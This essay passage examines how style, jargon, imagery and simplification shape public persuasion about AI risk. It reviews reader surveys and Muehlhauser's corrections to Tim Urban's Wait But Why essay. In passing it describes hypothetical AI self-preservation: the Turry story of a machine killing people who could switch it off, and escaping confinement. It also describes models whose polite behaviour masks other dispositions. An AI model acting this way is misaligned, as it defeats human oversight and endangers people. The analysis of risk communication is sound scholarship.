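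Alexander's main measure, chosen in advance, was the answer to "Overall, how concerned are you about AI risk?" on a scale from 1 to 10. About half the readers answered both before and after reading, and Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* reports an average rise of 0.5 points. All five groups ended with averages between 5 and 6. Readers of the four AI essays finished significantly more concerned than the control group, but their concern did not differ significantly by essay.

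Alexander also asked about separate steps in the argument, again from 1 to 10:

| How likely is it that... | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| we invent human-level AI before 2100? | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| human-level AI becomes superintelligent within 30 years? | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| human-level AI becomes superintelligent within one year? | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| a superintelligent AI turns hostile to humanity? | 6.4 | 6.8 |
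| a hostile superintelligence defeats humans? | 6.8 | 7.1 |

Four of the five answers rose slightly. Some essays spent much longer on certain steps than others did, so you would expect each to persuade readers most on the steps it covered at length, but Alexander found little sign of that. He thought people who became more worried in general might have raised all their answers. A reader called Salem went further and claimed that no argument had persuaded anyone, and that reading any essay on AI risk simply brings the danger to mind. The experiment can't rule this out, because the four essays made roughly the same case. To test Salem's claim, Alexander would have needed a fifth AI essay that was pleasant to read but badly argued.

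About two-thirds of the effect remained a month later, which is surprisingly high for a single essay. However, one reader counted 3,627 responses to the first survey and only 2,347 to the second. If people who found the subject silly were less likely to take the second survey, the true share is lower.

### How large a difference could the experiment have missed?

Dividing 3,627 people among five essays gives about 725 per group. To work out how precisely Alexander could compare two essays, we also need the standard deviation, which describes how widely individual answers spread around the average. Suppose it was 2.5 points. The standard error of the difference between two groups is then

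2.5 × √(1/725 + 1/725) ≈ 0.13,

and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 0.26 points. If two essays came out exactly level, one could still be better than the other by up to about a quarter of a point.

The standard deviation of 2.5 is an assumption, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. If the answers had been spread evenly from 1 to 10, the standard deviation would have been 2.9 and the margin 0.30. The largest possible standard deviation is 4.5, with half the readers answering 1 and half answering 10, and even then the margin would be 0.46.

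The average gain was only half a point, so a quarter of a point is large by comparison. A chatty essay could have been noticeably more effective than an academic one without Alexander being able to tell. He can rule out only larger differences, such as one style working several times as well as another on these readers.

One hint of a difference comes from the follow-up survey, where concern among readers of Cantor's academic essay had fallen back further over the month than in the other groups. Alexander put this down to noise. A reader called Sonata Green objected that Alexander had called this group's lead over the control group significant, although the group was now further from the other AI essay groups than from the control group. If the smaller gap is real, it is odd to call the bigger one noise. The objection is good, but anyone who searches the results for a striking gap will probably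 find one, so a gap found that way needs stronger evidence. The essay's length could also explain the gap, since Cantor said it was about 20% as long as the others, and people may remember less of a short essay.

### Who moved, and why

Another reader, PedroS, used Alexander's data to work out how many people each essay had persuaded and how many it had put off:

| Essay | Persuaded | No change | Put off |
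|---|---|---|---|
| Wait But Why (chatty) | 63.5% | 29.3% | 7.2% |
| Alexander (questions and answers) | 63.4% | 32.1% | 4.5% |
| Cantor (academic) | 61.9% | 33.6% | 4.5% |
| Cohen (jokes and pictures) | 64.3% | 31.4% | 4.3% |
| Carroll (control) | 50.4% | 44.1% | 5.5% |

The four AI essays again had almost identical results. Wait But Why put off a few more people than the others, but the gap was under three points. Only half the readers had answered before reading, which leaves about 360 per group, so a gap that small could easily be chance.

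Half the people in the last row, who read an essay about something else, also counted as persuaded. Some may have changed their answers because they had thought about the questions for longer, and some because Carroll's subject is close enough to AI to set them thinking. Others may have wanted to be polite. A reader called sconn admitted feeling obliged to raise some scores after reading, so as not to look closed to argument. By contrast, one person who had guessed they were in the control group repeated their earlier answers as well as they could remember them. Alexander had given half the sample no first questionnaire to reduce this problem, and said it made no difference to the results. But people who answered only after reading could still have answered out of politeness.

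The sample was also unusual. Only about 2% of readers had never heard of the debate about AI risk, and 60% said they knew it fairly well. They were also, as Alexander said, people who like his writing. Someone who already knows the argument has little reason to change their mind when they read it again in a different tone. The 38% who were only a little familiar with the subject moved by 0.8 points, compared with 0.5 for the whole sample, but Alexander wasn't confident that the difference was real.

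Newcomers seem easier to persuade. At the Harvard book talk, Kestin and Soares found that people who knew little about the subject raised their estimate of the risk by 12 percentage points on average. Those who had heard a great deal raised theirs by 3, and the ten self-described experts lowered theirs by 4, although only two of them changed their answer. So a style that makes no difference to Alexander's readers could still matter for people hearing the argument for the first time. Nobody appears to have repeated his experiment on such people.

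### Hating an essay that works

Readers' comments on Slate Star Codex give the impression that style matters a great deal. Galle called Cantor's academic essay "long, wordy, and dry", although it was by far the shortest. Another reader gave up in the second paragraph. Brendan Long picked out a sentence about von Neumann's theory of microeconomics and the "convergent behavior" of rational machines. He asked how anyone outside the field was supposed to understand it, and a mathematician replied that he hated the sentence too.

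Others liked the essay for the same reason. One reader, williamgr, thought it could have appeared in a good popular science or philosophy magazine, and that its mainstream tone would reassure people that the ideas were sensible. Cantor said this was his aim, because he didn't want readers to wonder whether he was "like, a crazy person". Deiseach found the style clear and direct but was not convinced. She said that talk of machines rebuilding the universe sounds too much like science fiction to worry the average person, and she blamed the content for this. If she is right, sober prose can make the author seem sane without making the forecast seem much less strange.

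The chatty essay divided people just as sharply. Deiseach thought it was the worst essay, partly because its graphs were unlabelled, and said she would normally have stopped reading after two paragraphs. Unirt had first learned about AI risk from it and then read more serious essays. PedroS couldn't understand how it could have a positive effect on anybody, but then saw in the data that it had persuaded as many people as the others.

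Readers complained of condescension in both styles. One felt that Cohen, by using jokes and pictures, treated him as someone who couldn't hold a thought for more than five seconds. Rebecca Friedman stopped reading Cantor's essay when he told her she was thinking that a machine with the goal of making paperclips would realise that the goal is stupid. She had grown up on science fiction and was not thinking that. Cantor replied that he had expected most readers to raise that objection. He may have been right, but he could have answered it without attributing it to her.

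These comments come from people who felt strongly enough to write them, so they are a poor guide to the average reader. But they are a reason for writers to be careful about choosing a style by asking friends which draft they like better. Some readers in this experiment strongly liked or disliked a style, yet the styles were almost equally persuasive.

The same problem affects a small study of AI researchers. In *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling*, Gates and Burns (2022) showed 28 people who had published at the main machine-learning conferences several introductions to AI safety. The researchers rated how much they liked each text, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was. They preferred technical pieces by other machine-learning researchers to philosophical ones, and their favourite was a series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt. Several complained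 about speculation and asked for empirical evidence.

That seems to favour a formal, technical style, at least for technical readers, but commenters pointed out that Steinhardt's posts barely mention existential risk. An article that leaves out the controversial part is easier to agree with, and one on an unrelated topic might have won. Readers may also have been responding to the author's standing in their field. One commenter suggested testing this by swapping the names on the articles. That would be a good experiment, but Gates doubted that they would have the time, money and access to researchers to run it.

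### Articles, videos and trusted outlets

The Existential Risk Observatory has tested published articles and videos on people who hadn't gone looking for them. Otto (2023), in *Paper Summary*, describes the first round, for which Alexia Georgiadis recruited 500 Americans and Dutch people through Prolific. She divided them among ten surveys of 50 people, each survey using a different article or video. Before and after reading or watching it, participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century.

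The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Participants also listed the most likely causes of extinction before and after, and Georgiadis counted awareness as raised if AI moved up a person's list or newly appeared on it. By that measure, awareness rose in 40% of participants on average, ranging from 26% to 64% depending on the item.

None of the ten surveys had a control group. In Alexander's experiment, half of the control readers became more concerned after reading an essay on another subject, so some of Georgiadis's participants would probably have become more concerned anyway. The figures therefore probably overstate the effect of the articles and videos, although we can't tell by how much.

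This problem affects comparisons between the items less, because whatever inflates one survey should inflate them all. Videos raised the estimate by an average of 4.8 percentage points more than articles, and Otto reports that chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Seeing and hearing a speaker might persuade people more than reading does, but there were only three videos, and they differed from the seven articles in content as well as format. Three of the articles came from Dutch newspapers, and one of those had a headline about the government's digital agenda, whereas one of the videos was by the YouTube entertainer PewDiePie and was titled "WE ARE ALL GOING TO D1E".

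The most effective item seems to have been a CNN clip featuring Stephen Hawking. One commenter credited Hawking's reputation. Another, Jakub Kraus, replied that most of the clip is an interview with the filmmaker James Barrat, and that a CNBC article mostly about Hawking had not been especially effective. Kraus thought the clip might have worked because Barrat is an excellent speaker. That is a reasonable guess, but a single clip can't confirm it.

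In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory ran seven more surveys, again with 50 people each, all of them in the United States. This time it also asked participants how concerned they were, on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Item | Awareness raised | Rise in extinction estimate (points) | Rise in concern (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist | 52% | about 8 | 1.5 |
| CNN | 48% | 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC | 48% | 9 | 1.3 |
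| Time (Yudkowsky) | 48% | 11 | 1.3 |
| Fox News video | about 30% | about 8 | 0.7 |
| Fox News article | about 30% | about 4 | 0.9 |

The seventh item was another article in Time, by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy. It raised concern by 1.3 points, the same as Yudkowsky's article, but raised the extinction estimate by only about 4 points.

More than 80% of participants trusted The Economist, CNBC, CNN and Time at least to some degree, compared with 55% and 62% in the two Fox surveys. The Existential Risk Observatory concluded that trusted outlets raise awareness more. That is plausible, but only 50 people took each survey, so each percentage in the awareness column has a margin of error of about 13 or 14 points. The largest gap in the table, 22 points between The Economist and Fox, has a margin of about 19. The two articles in Time also had quite different effects on the estimate, despite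 coming from the same outlet.

Even if the pattern is real, it may be due more to the participants than to Fox. Commenting on the first round, Peter Wildeford pointed out that people on Prolific are more liberal and better educated than Americans in general, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. Fox viewers might well trust the outlets in the opposite order and respond accordingly. This table is therefore not a good reason for a campaigner who wants to reach conservatives to avoid Fox.

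Longer articles also tended to raise awareness more, and so did longer videos, though less clearly. This runs against the common advice to keep things short. But there were few items and some large exceptions. For example, a Washington Post article did much worse than a Salon article of similar length. No one compared long and short versions of the same article, so the longer items may just have been better.

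### Changing the words and keeping the content

In all these comparisons, the texts differed in content as well as style. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* by writing two versions of the same text. They studied *anthropomorphic* language, which describes a machine as if it were a person. Such language is common in informal writing about AI, and critics say it misleads people about what the machines can do.

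Hou and colleagues edited published articles about AI to make two versions. They wrote in one that nobody fully understands how large language models "think and make the decisions they do", and in the other that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". They made a similar pair about recommendation systems, the software that suggests what to watch or buy. American participants recruited through Prolific read seven or eight pages. Before and after reading, they answered questions such as whether humans might lose control of AI, whether it will replace workers and whether it is good for society. The researchers excluded people who did badly on a reading test, which left 815 responses.

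To estimate the effect of the wording, they subtracted the average change among people who read the plain version from the average change among people who read the anthropomorphic one. This removes anything that affects both groups equally, such as politeness or a second look at the questions. They then calculated *Bayes factors*, which compare how well the data fit two hypotheses. A Bayes factor of 4 in favour of "no effect" means the results are four times as probable if the wording makes no difference as if it does.

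With both kinds of AI combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures, including fear of losing control, and was inconclusive on the other. As the researchers say, they could have missed a small effect, or one that builds up over years of reading about machines that "think". But a writer who occasionally says that an AI "decides" something probably won't mislead readers or alarm them.

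Of the 815 participants, 97 read unedited excerpts about catastrophic dangers from AI instead of either version of these texts. They came away with a clearly worse opinion of AI's effect on society, and Hou and colleagues suggest that substance may matter more than style. But the excerpts were also more alarmed in tone than the other texts, so either content or tone could explain the result. The evidence on whether these readers became more afraid of losing control of AI was inconclusive, which is surprising given that they had read several pages about catastrophe.

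### Jargon

Writers who want a less formal style are most often told to remove jargon. The best evidence for that advice comes from outside AI. In an online experiment with 393 people during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, Shulman and Bullock (2020, *Don't dumb it down*) varied the amount of jargon in messages about COVID-19, flood risk and federal emergency policy. Jargon made the messages about floods and emergency policy harder to process and less persuasive, but it did not affect the persuasiveness of the message about COVID-19.

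Shulman and Bullock propose that people will work through difficult language when the matter is urgent to them. Alternatively, the vocabulary of the pandemic may no longer have been difficult, because by then people had been hearing it every day. The first explanation implies that a writer can use technical terms once readers are worried, while the second implies that readers need to know the terms already.

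Both would help explain why Cantor's academic essay did about as well as the chatty ones on the day people read them. Alexander's readers had volunteered to read about AI risk, and most already knew the terms. For most Americans, AI is more like the flood than the pandemic, since very few name technology as the country's most important problem. Jargon would probably put them off, but this hasn't been established. A review of pandemic messages, *Health authorities' health risk communication with the public during pandemics*, found only four studies on jargon and described the evidence as sparse. Only one of the four was an experiment, and it is probably Shulman and Bullock's, since it had the same result for COVID-19.

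Removing jargon doesn't guarantee a readable text either. One of the four studies looked at guidance from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that had adjusted its scientific vocabulary for different audiences. The documents were still hard to understand because the pages were packed with text. Simpler language also risks the *easiness effect*, in which readers accept simplified science more readily and rely more on their own judgement of it.

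It is harder to assess how jokes affect persuasion than how jargon does. Wait But Why and Cohen used jokes and Cantor didn't, but their essays also differed in length, argument and pictures. A fair test would give some newcomers to the topic an essay with jokes and others the same essay without them, then ask both groups how much they believe its forecast, once after reading and again a month later.

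## What is lost when the argument is made easy to read?

In Alexander's 2016 experiment, Tim Urban's chatty essay *The AI Revolution* persuaded readers about as well as an academic one, but Alexander didn't check whether they had understood the argument correctly. Urban had published the essay in two parts on his blog, Wait But Why, starting on 22 January 2015. It is a good case for studying what is lost in an easy style, because Luke Muehlhauser, an expert then at MIRI, went through it passage by passage and published his corrections that May.

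### How Urban makes it easy

Part 1, which Gizmodo Australia republished, begins by imagining that you use a time machine to fetch a man from 1750 and show him cars and phones. The shock might kill him. To do the same to somebody else, he would have to go back to about 12,000 BC, and that person would have to go back more than 100,000 years. Urban calls each jump a "Die Progress Unit", a joke he uses to explain, without a formula, Kurzweil's idea that progress accelerates.

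Urban addresses the reader as "you" throughout, swears a little, and answers objections before the reader has formed them. He expects readers to react to his forecast with "Cool….but nahhhhhhh", and gives three reasons: people assume change will be steady, judge the trend from the last few years, and trust their own experience too much.

In Part 2 of his Wait But Why series on AI (2015), Urban places optimistic experts in Confident Corner and worried ones on Anxious Avenue. He pictures humanity wobbling along a balance beam, with extinction on one side and immortality on the other, and says superintelligence will probably knock us off. He explains the danger with a story about Turry, a machine that a small company builds to produce handwritten marketing cards. Its only goal is to write as many cards as possible, ever more accurately. The engineers connect it to the internet for an hour, and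 a month later everyone on Earth is dead. Turry then covers the planet with stacks of paper reading "We love our customers". It kills people not out of hatred but because they could switch it off and their atoms are useful.

Urban's essay was popular with readers. In *Wait But Why*, a post on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, Guan (2015) recommended it as a perfect primer for the layperson. On LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, *New, Brief Popular-Level Introduction to AI Risks and Superintelligence* praised Urban for sounding urgent without "signaling paranoia or fringe-ness". In *Superintelligent AI, humanity's final invention*, the blogger Jason Kottke (2015) quoted the passage in which a machine's intelligence rises from the level of a "village idiot" to Einstein's and beyond. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on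 AI safety, has made an audio version of the essay's first part.

Muehlhauser thought the two posts were probably among the most-read introductions to the subject since Kurzweil's book, so any mistakes in them would have reached many readers.

### What Muehlhauser corrected

In *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence*, Muehlhauser (2015) generally agreed with Urban and admitted that some of his own comments were nit-picky. His correction about dates is one of these. Urban reported that the median expert gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040. Muehlhauser pointed out that this figure combines several surveys, some of them mostly of people who weren't AI scientists, and that the most-cited AI scientists gave 2050. He noted that the difference isn't big, and Urban's argument doesn't depend on it.

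Muehlhauser's correction about speed matters more. Urban wrote that many thinkers expect AI to go from human level to superintelligence very quickly. In his example of how this might happen, a machine reaches the level of a four-year-old, solves the hardest problem in physics within an hour, and 90 minutes later is 170,000 times more intelligent than a human. Muehlhauser replied that this is a minority view. In the survey Urban cites in Part 2, the median respondent gave only a 10% chance that the step would take two years or less, let alone 90 minutes. Muehlhauser added that a machine learns partly by interacting with the world, and that even a one-second experiment is slow for a mind this fast.

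The basic warning still holds after this correction, since a powerful machine with the wrong goal would be dangerous however long it took to build. But Urban also concludes that we will have "one and only one shot", because the first superintelligence will probably be the last. That conclusion depends on a fast climb. If the climb took twenty years, people might see weaker machines go wrong and have time to respond, and several rival machines might exist by then. Urban specifies "in the case of a fast takeoff" when he explains how one machine could permanently suppress its competitors, but he omits this condition from his conclusion.

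Elsewhere Urban merged being harmless so far with having goals that would stay safe in a much more powerful machine. He calls an AI Friendly if it has a positive impact on humanity, so in his telling Turry started off Friendly and later turned Unfriendly. Muehlhauser objected that, as people in the field use the word, an AI that becomes Unfriendly was Unfriendly all along but too weak to do any harm.

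The meaning of "Friendly" affects what engineers can conclude from a machine's behaviour. They can check whether a machine has been harmless so far by watching what it does, but good behaviour from a weak machine is much poorer evidence that its goals are safe. If Friendly means having safe goals, Robotica's engineers made their mistake before they connected Turry to anything. Urban partly corrects this later, when he explains that Turry never switched sides and "just kept doing her thing", but a few paragraphs after that he again calls the early Turry "by definition, Friendly AI".

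Urban also presented disagreement among experts as agreement. He expected Kurzweil's critics to say that immortality and Kurzweil's other predictions obviously can't happen, but was surprised to find that most of them thought they could, provided we reach superintelligence safely. He quoted Bostrom as an example. Muehlhauser answered that Bostrom and Kurzweil are both famous futurists, and that most AI scientists probably would say these things obviously can't happen. This was only a guess, but he had no motive to exaggerate the opposition, because he agrees with Bostrom and Kurzweil about what superintelligence could achieve. Urban's mistake is easy to make because people who think superintelligence is impossible seldom write books about it, so anyone who reads up on the subject will mostly encounter people who think it is possible.

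The same thing happened with nanotechnology. Urban thought we were "on the verge of conquering" it and reported that Kurzweil expected it by the 2020s. Muehlhauser suspected that almost no nanotechnologists would agree, if Kurzweil meant machines that build things atom by atom, and a commenter doing a doctorate in computational nanotechnology said he had probably never met one who did. Urban also vouched for Kurzweil's record as a forecaster, linking to an article that said 86% of Kurzweil's predictions were right. That figure came from Kurzweil's own grading, and independent graders gave him a much lower score.

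Many scientists reject the prospect of immortality, but this leaves the essay's warning mostly unaffected, because a reader can fear extinction without believing in immortality. It weakens the hopeful half more. Urban ends by admitting that the thought of not dying makes him less keen on being "over-the-top cautious", and a reader who knew how many scientists reject that prospect would be less tempted to accept the extra risk.

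### A staircase with no measurements

Muehlhauser didn't challenge Urban's main analogy, although the argument relies on it more than it should. Urban arranges animals on a staircase by intelligence, with chimps below us and empty steps above. A machine two steps above us would be as far ahead of us as we are of chimps. A chimp can see a skyscraper but can't grasp that somebody built it, and thinking thousands of times faster wouldn't help. The analogy explains very well that superintelligence could mean a better kind of thinking as well as a faster one.

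Urban then treats the steps as units and estimates how quickly a machine could climb them. It might take years to climb from the chimp's step to the next, hours to climb a step once it is two above us, and a second to climb four once it is ten above us. He concedes in a note that the animals' positions aren't based on numerical data. Nobody can say how long a step takes to climb without having measured the steps. And like MIRI's chimpanzee comparison, the drawing can't show that AI will get that far ahead of us.

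Urban also infers from the staircase that there is "no way to know" what superintelligence would do, and that anyone who pretends otherwise doesn't understand the word. He then spends thousands of words predicting what it would do, from curing old age to talking its way out of any confinement. The two can be reconciled, because you can predict that a grandmaster will beat you at chess without predicting any of the moves. Similarly, you can predict that a machine with almost any goal will try to avoid being switched off. Urban makes this argument in the story of Turry, but it depends on the machine's goals and doesn't need the staircase.

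The balance beam has a similar fault, because someone on a beam either falls off one side or stays on. One blogger read it this way in Mike Industries' *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2016), calling the most likely outcomes "startlingly binary". Urban did say the result might be "something in between", and his survey leaves plenty of room for that. On average, respondents gave 52% to a good or extremely good outcome from human-level AI, 31% to a bad or extremely bad one and 17% to a roughly neutral one. Urban concluded that experts are pretty sure AI will be a huge deal, but the 52% includes merely good outcomes, which need not involve immortality.

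### One claim at three levels of precision

Urban's forecast for superintelligence itself shows how a claim hardens as a writer simplifies it. Müller and Bostrom, who ran the survey in 2013, had asked how likely superintelligence was within two years of human-level AI, and within thirty. The median answers were 10% and 75%. Urban wanted the point at which the chance would reach 50%, and guessed 20 years "for ballpark purposes". That is reasonable, since a straight line between the two answers gets there after

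2 + 28 × (50 − 10)/(75 − 10) ≈ 19 years.

He added his 20 years to 2040 and got 2060. Later, he wrote that "the median expert put that moment at 2060", although 2060 was his own estimate.

Here is the claim in three versions:

1. Experts expect superintelligence by 2060.
2. In a 2013 survey, the typical respondent gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040 and thought superintelligence would probably follow within thirty years.
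3. In 2013, Müller and Bostrom surveyed several groups, not all of them AI scientists, and told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040. For the further step to superintelligence, the median was 10% within two years and 75% within thirty. The most-cited AI scientists put the 50% date for human-level AI at 2050.

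Anyone who writes the first version is claiming that experts agree and that they expect superintelligence by 2061. If it hasn't arrived by then, readers will conclude that the experts were wrong.

The second version commits its author to much less. If human-level AI hasn't arrived by 2040, that doesn't refute someone who gave it even odds, just as tails doesn't refute someone who gave even odds of heads. The author is also only reporting what some people thought in 2013, and could add that they may have been mistaken.

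In the third version, the author states more facts about the survey and commits to even less about the future. Any reader can check the figures and object if they are wrong, but the respondents' dates rest on an assumption that a world war would break. This version also shows that the experts and the wider group differed. But it is much longer, and most of the improvement came with the second version, which is only 19 words longer than the first.

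### Easy texts and overconfident readers

Readers who find a text hard at least know that they haven't mastered the subject. Easier texts tend to persuade people more and also lead them to overestimate how well they can judge the claims, according to Scharrer's (2021) summary of research on this "easiness effect". That research includes *The seduction of easiness* (Scharrer, Bromme and colleagues, 2012), which studied whether the way a text presents science affects how far laypeople rely on their own evaluation of it.

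The best-known of these experiments is *When science becomes too easy* (2017), by Lisa Scharrer, Yvonne Rupieper, Marc Stadtler and Rainer Bromme. They gave 73 non-experts articles supporting scientific claims, some from the mainstream press and others written for experts. According to The Psychologist, participants agreed more with a claim after reading a popular article than after reading one for experts, and felt more confident that they understood the issue. They still weren't fully confident, but were less likely to say they needed to consult an expert.

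The popular articles gave readers little reason for this confidence. Times Higher Education's *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy* reports that the information in them was far from extensive. Scharrer's team suspect that jargon and detail remind readers how complicated a subject is. When a text is easy to read, readers may assume they understand the whole subject.

Agreeing more with a claim isn't a mistake if the claim is true, so the loss of interest in experts is the more worrying result. That result came from one study, and Chemistry World's *Research has opened the debate on science communication in the post-truth era* pointed to its 73 participants, the moderate size of the effect and the number of psychology findings that other researchers have failed to replicate. The warning is fair, but the effect has been found again since. A team at the University of Cologne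 compared video summaries of scientific studies and found that simpler language and pictures helped people understand the science, but also made them find the videos more credible and feel better able to evaluate the study for themselves.

All of this comes from general science communication, and it may not fully apply to superintelligence. In medicine, a reader who feels out of their depth can ask a doctor and will usually get an answer that most doctors would accept. Someone who asks an expert about superintelligence could get Kurzweil, Bostrom or a computer scientist who thinks both are talking nonsense. It would help this reader most to know that the experts disagree, and what they disagree about. Urban tells readers several times that the experts are in a heated debate, so his readers may be less overconfident than other readers of easy-to-read science writing.

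### In defence of leaving things out

A readable account can inform people who would never finish a more exact one. Few of Urban's readers would otherwise have read Bostrom's book, and many would have kept getting their ideas about AI from films. Even people who welcomed Muehlhauser's corrections made this point in the comments beneath them. Rob Miles thought Urban had come closer to the truth than almost anyone else writing for the same audience. Paul Torek said the essay was better than almost anything else most of its readers would see on the internet. A LessWrong reader without much background in mathematics or computing found no new core ideas in Part 1, but felt surer of the old ones after reading it.

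Urban's essay is already long. A fan on Product Hunt counted 23,532 words, or about an hour and a half of reading, and made a much shorter version. If Urban had included every qualification that Muehlhauser wanted, fewer people would have read the essay, and someone would have cut the qualifications to shorten it.

This is a good defence of the time machine, the jokes and Turry. It also justifies using the combined survey, because explaining which groups Müller and Bostrom had asked would have taken a paragraph, and the date would have moved by only ten years. But it doesn't excuse simplifications that don't make the text easier to read. "A minority of thinkers" is shorter than "many of the thinkers in this field", and just as easy to read. "Turry was never Friendly, only weak" is shorter than the sentence it would replace, and a better line. Writers should judge a qualification by how many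 words it adds and how much the conclusion would change without it. By that test, Urban could have fixed his most serious errors without making the argument harder to read.

### Putting the details back

Urban's own solution was to put extra thoughts behind clickable blue circles and sources behind gray squares, which he warns are boring. This lets casual readers carry on while sceptical ones check the references. But he put the admission about the staircase in a blue circle, next to a remark about how proud he is of his animal drawings, so readers who skip that note miss a reason to doubt the argument. Notes are a good place for sources and digressions, but a qualification that affects the conclusion should be in the main text.

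Publishing corrections has worked unevenly. When a LessWrong reader noticed that Urban had misdescribed the 2040 result, Urban fixed the wording. He did even better with "gray goo", the idea that tiny self-copying machines might get out of control and eat all life on Earth. Eric Drexler, the engineer who coined the phrase, emailed Urban to say that this scare story "belongs with the zombies", and Urban quoted him directly below it. But in August 2026, more than eleven years after Muehlhauser's reply, most of the passages Muehlhauser had criticized in Part 2 were still there.

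Errors are even harder to correct in copies. Urban wrote that scientists had recently emulated a flatworm's brain, and Muehlhauser replied, "No we haven't." In Gizmodo Australia's copy, the sentence reads that "we've not yet just recently been able to" do it, apparently after a partial correction. Two sentences later, the copy says that we have conquered the tiny worm brain and that an ant might be next.

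Muehlhauser's reply was itself a correction, but it also presented a disputed claim as agreed. It ended with a story about Bruce, a security expert who has three years to make Microsoft Windows impossible to hack. Bruce says it can't be done, because nobody designed Windows for that. Muehlhauser's point was that most early designs for human-level AI would be equally impossible to make safe afterwards, whatever goals their builders gave them. In October 2017 he changed the paragraph and added a dated note saying that this was contentious and that some people who had thought about it a lot were relatively optimistic. The dated note is better than a silent change because returning readers can see that he changed his mind.

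Writers can also state how confident they are, but Urban does this inconsistently. Just before the story of the 90-minute climb, he assures readers that "every single thing I'm going to say is real". In Part 2, he insists that nobody in the world knows what will happen. General statements like these don't help readers tell solid claims from guesses. Writing "most experts think this would take far longer" next to the story would have helped.

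Hardly anyone has tested whether such remedies work. Salzmann (2025) tested whether social media reactions, including some that add knowledge, could counter the easiness effect in video summaries of research. Those reactions are similar to a comment from Muehlhauser underneath the essay, but watching a short video is very different from reading for an hour and a half. Researchers don't appear to have tested layered notes, dated corrections or stated confidence on an essay about superintelligence. Urban could start by counting how many of his readers clicked on the note about the staircase.

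## What do pictures do to the reader's judgement?

Urban's staircase would be less convincing without the drawing. If he had only written that a machine might be "two steps" cleverer than us, readers might have asked how big a step is. The drawing shows steps of much the same height, so the question doesn't come up. Other pictures in writing about AI risk also fill in something the text leaves open, and readers may not notice that they have accepted a claim.

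### What the usual pictures imply

The best-known picture is a still from one of the *Terminator* films, usually a metal skeleton with red eyes and a gun. It implies that the danger has a body, hates people and fights them on foot, so soldiers could shoot back. Hardly anyone who warns about superintelligence expects this. Even in the films, Skynet kills most of its victims without a body, by starting a nuclear war. Editors use the skeleton because a computer launching missiles makes a dull photograph, so readers don't see the part of the story closest to the real argument.

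A gentler choice is the white humanoid robot, often shown with its hand on its chin or an equation in front of it. It still has a body, and it seems to think as we do, at about our level. A reader wouldn't guess from this picture that the forecast is about software that could run as thousands of copies at once.

Pictures of a glowing brain floating in blue space imply that engineers are copying the human brain. *Better Images of AI*, a guide for people who choose or make such pictures, points out that very little AI research tries to do this (Dihal and Duarte, 2023). The brain also isn't doing anything, so viewers can't tell from the picture why anyone would be worried about AI.

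AI researchers have their own picture, the "shoggoth", a huge creature with tentacles and many eyes, wearing a small smiley-face mask. It spread online after the release of ChatGPT. The name comes from a horror story by H. P. Lovecraft in which the shoggoths are servants who rebel against their makers. The creature stands for a language model that has learned from vast amounts of text, and the mask for the later training that makes it polite. The picture illustrates a serious argument, close to Muehlhauser's point about Turry, that good behaviour may reveal little about what is underneath. The argument only needs the model to be unfamiliar, but the drawing also makes it look hostile, and people who don't know the joke will see only a monster.

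Urban's stick figures are the least frightening of these pictures. They make the author seem friendly and the subject seem simple. But they have an advantage over a photorealistic robot, because nobody will mistake them for a machine that a company has built.

A steep growth curve looks more like evidence than any of the other pictures, and it is evidence if it plots real data. But much of its drama comes from the choice of scale. Suppose some measure of AI doubles every year for ten years. On an ordinary axis, the line has reached only 3% of its final height after five years, and half of the climb comes in the tenth year, so the line looks nearly flat at first and then very steep. On a logarithmic axis, where every doubling takes up the same height, the same numbers make a straight line.

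Where the curve seems to take off also depends on where the chart ends. If it stops after seven years, it still has a flat start and a steep finish, with half of the climb in the seventh year. Readers who conclude that we have just reached the steep part may therefore be responding only to where the author ended the chart. One of Urban's graphs has a stick figure standing just before the line shoots upwards, with no numbers on either axis. It could help people who underestimate compound growth to imagine it, but it doesn't show that we are where the figure stands. Any such curve also implies that progress will be smooth, and that whatever is on the vertical axis is a good measure of intelligence or danger.

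### The case against robots and blue brains

The Better Images of AI project has offered a free library of alternative pictures since 2021. Dihal and Duarte based their guide on roundtables and workshops with more than 100 people from technology, the media, education, research, policy and the arts. They advise against:

- white robots and other human-looking machines;
- human brains;
- the falling computer code of the *Matrix* films, and other science-fiction references;
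- white men in suits;
- robot versions of Michelangelo's *The Creation of Adam*;
- the colour blue.

They object to pictures of humanoid robots because these hide the people responsible for a system and "sow misplaced fears" of machines overthrowing us. They also think the two touching hands of *The Creation of Adam* make AI look like a god and its developer divine. Stock photographs that use this image may therefore be adding to the religious associations that critics find in the forecasts.

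Their complaint that blue nudges people towards acceptance and resignation comes from the philosopher Alberto Romele. He also worries that people who see thousands of these images become numb to urgent questions about AI. He doesn't think more accurate images would solve this, and would prefer ones ambiguous enough to make people think, such as an artist's sculpture of black cubes that creep around the floor for no obvious reason. His argument is philosophical, and he has not measured whether the images numb people.

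Dihal and Duarte do want accuracy. They propose four tests for a picture:

1. Honesty: it shows what the technology can do and nothing more.
2. Humanity: it shows people working with AI, and doesn't make the AI look like a person.
3. Necessity: the story really needs a picture of AI. An article about AI in farming may be better off with a farm.
4. Specificity: it shows the particular technology or effect in the story.

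These are sensible tests for an article about a hospital's new software. But a forecast of superintelligence is about something the technology can't do yet, so no picture of it could pass the honesty test. Dihal and Duarte object to pictures that suggest superintelligence is imminent, and they describe AI technologies as "highly specialised". That was debatable in 2023 and is a poor description of the general-purpose models of 2026. Their advice therefore includes a view about the forecast, and a writer who disagrees with that view need not accept all of the advice, but could still agree with them about the Terminator.

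The replacement images also frame the subject. AI4Media, a European research network, commissioned artists and invited submissions for the library, and got 14 new images that show human labour, power and the extraction of resources. These are real subjects, but a reader who sees a mine above an article about AI will probably think about present harms.

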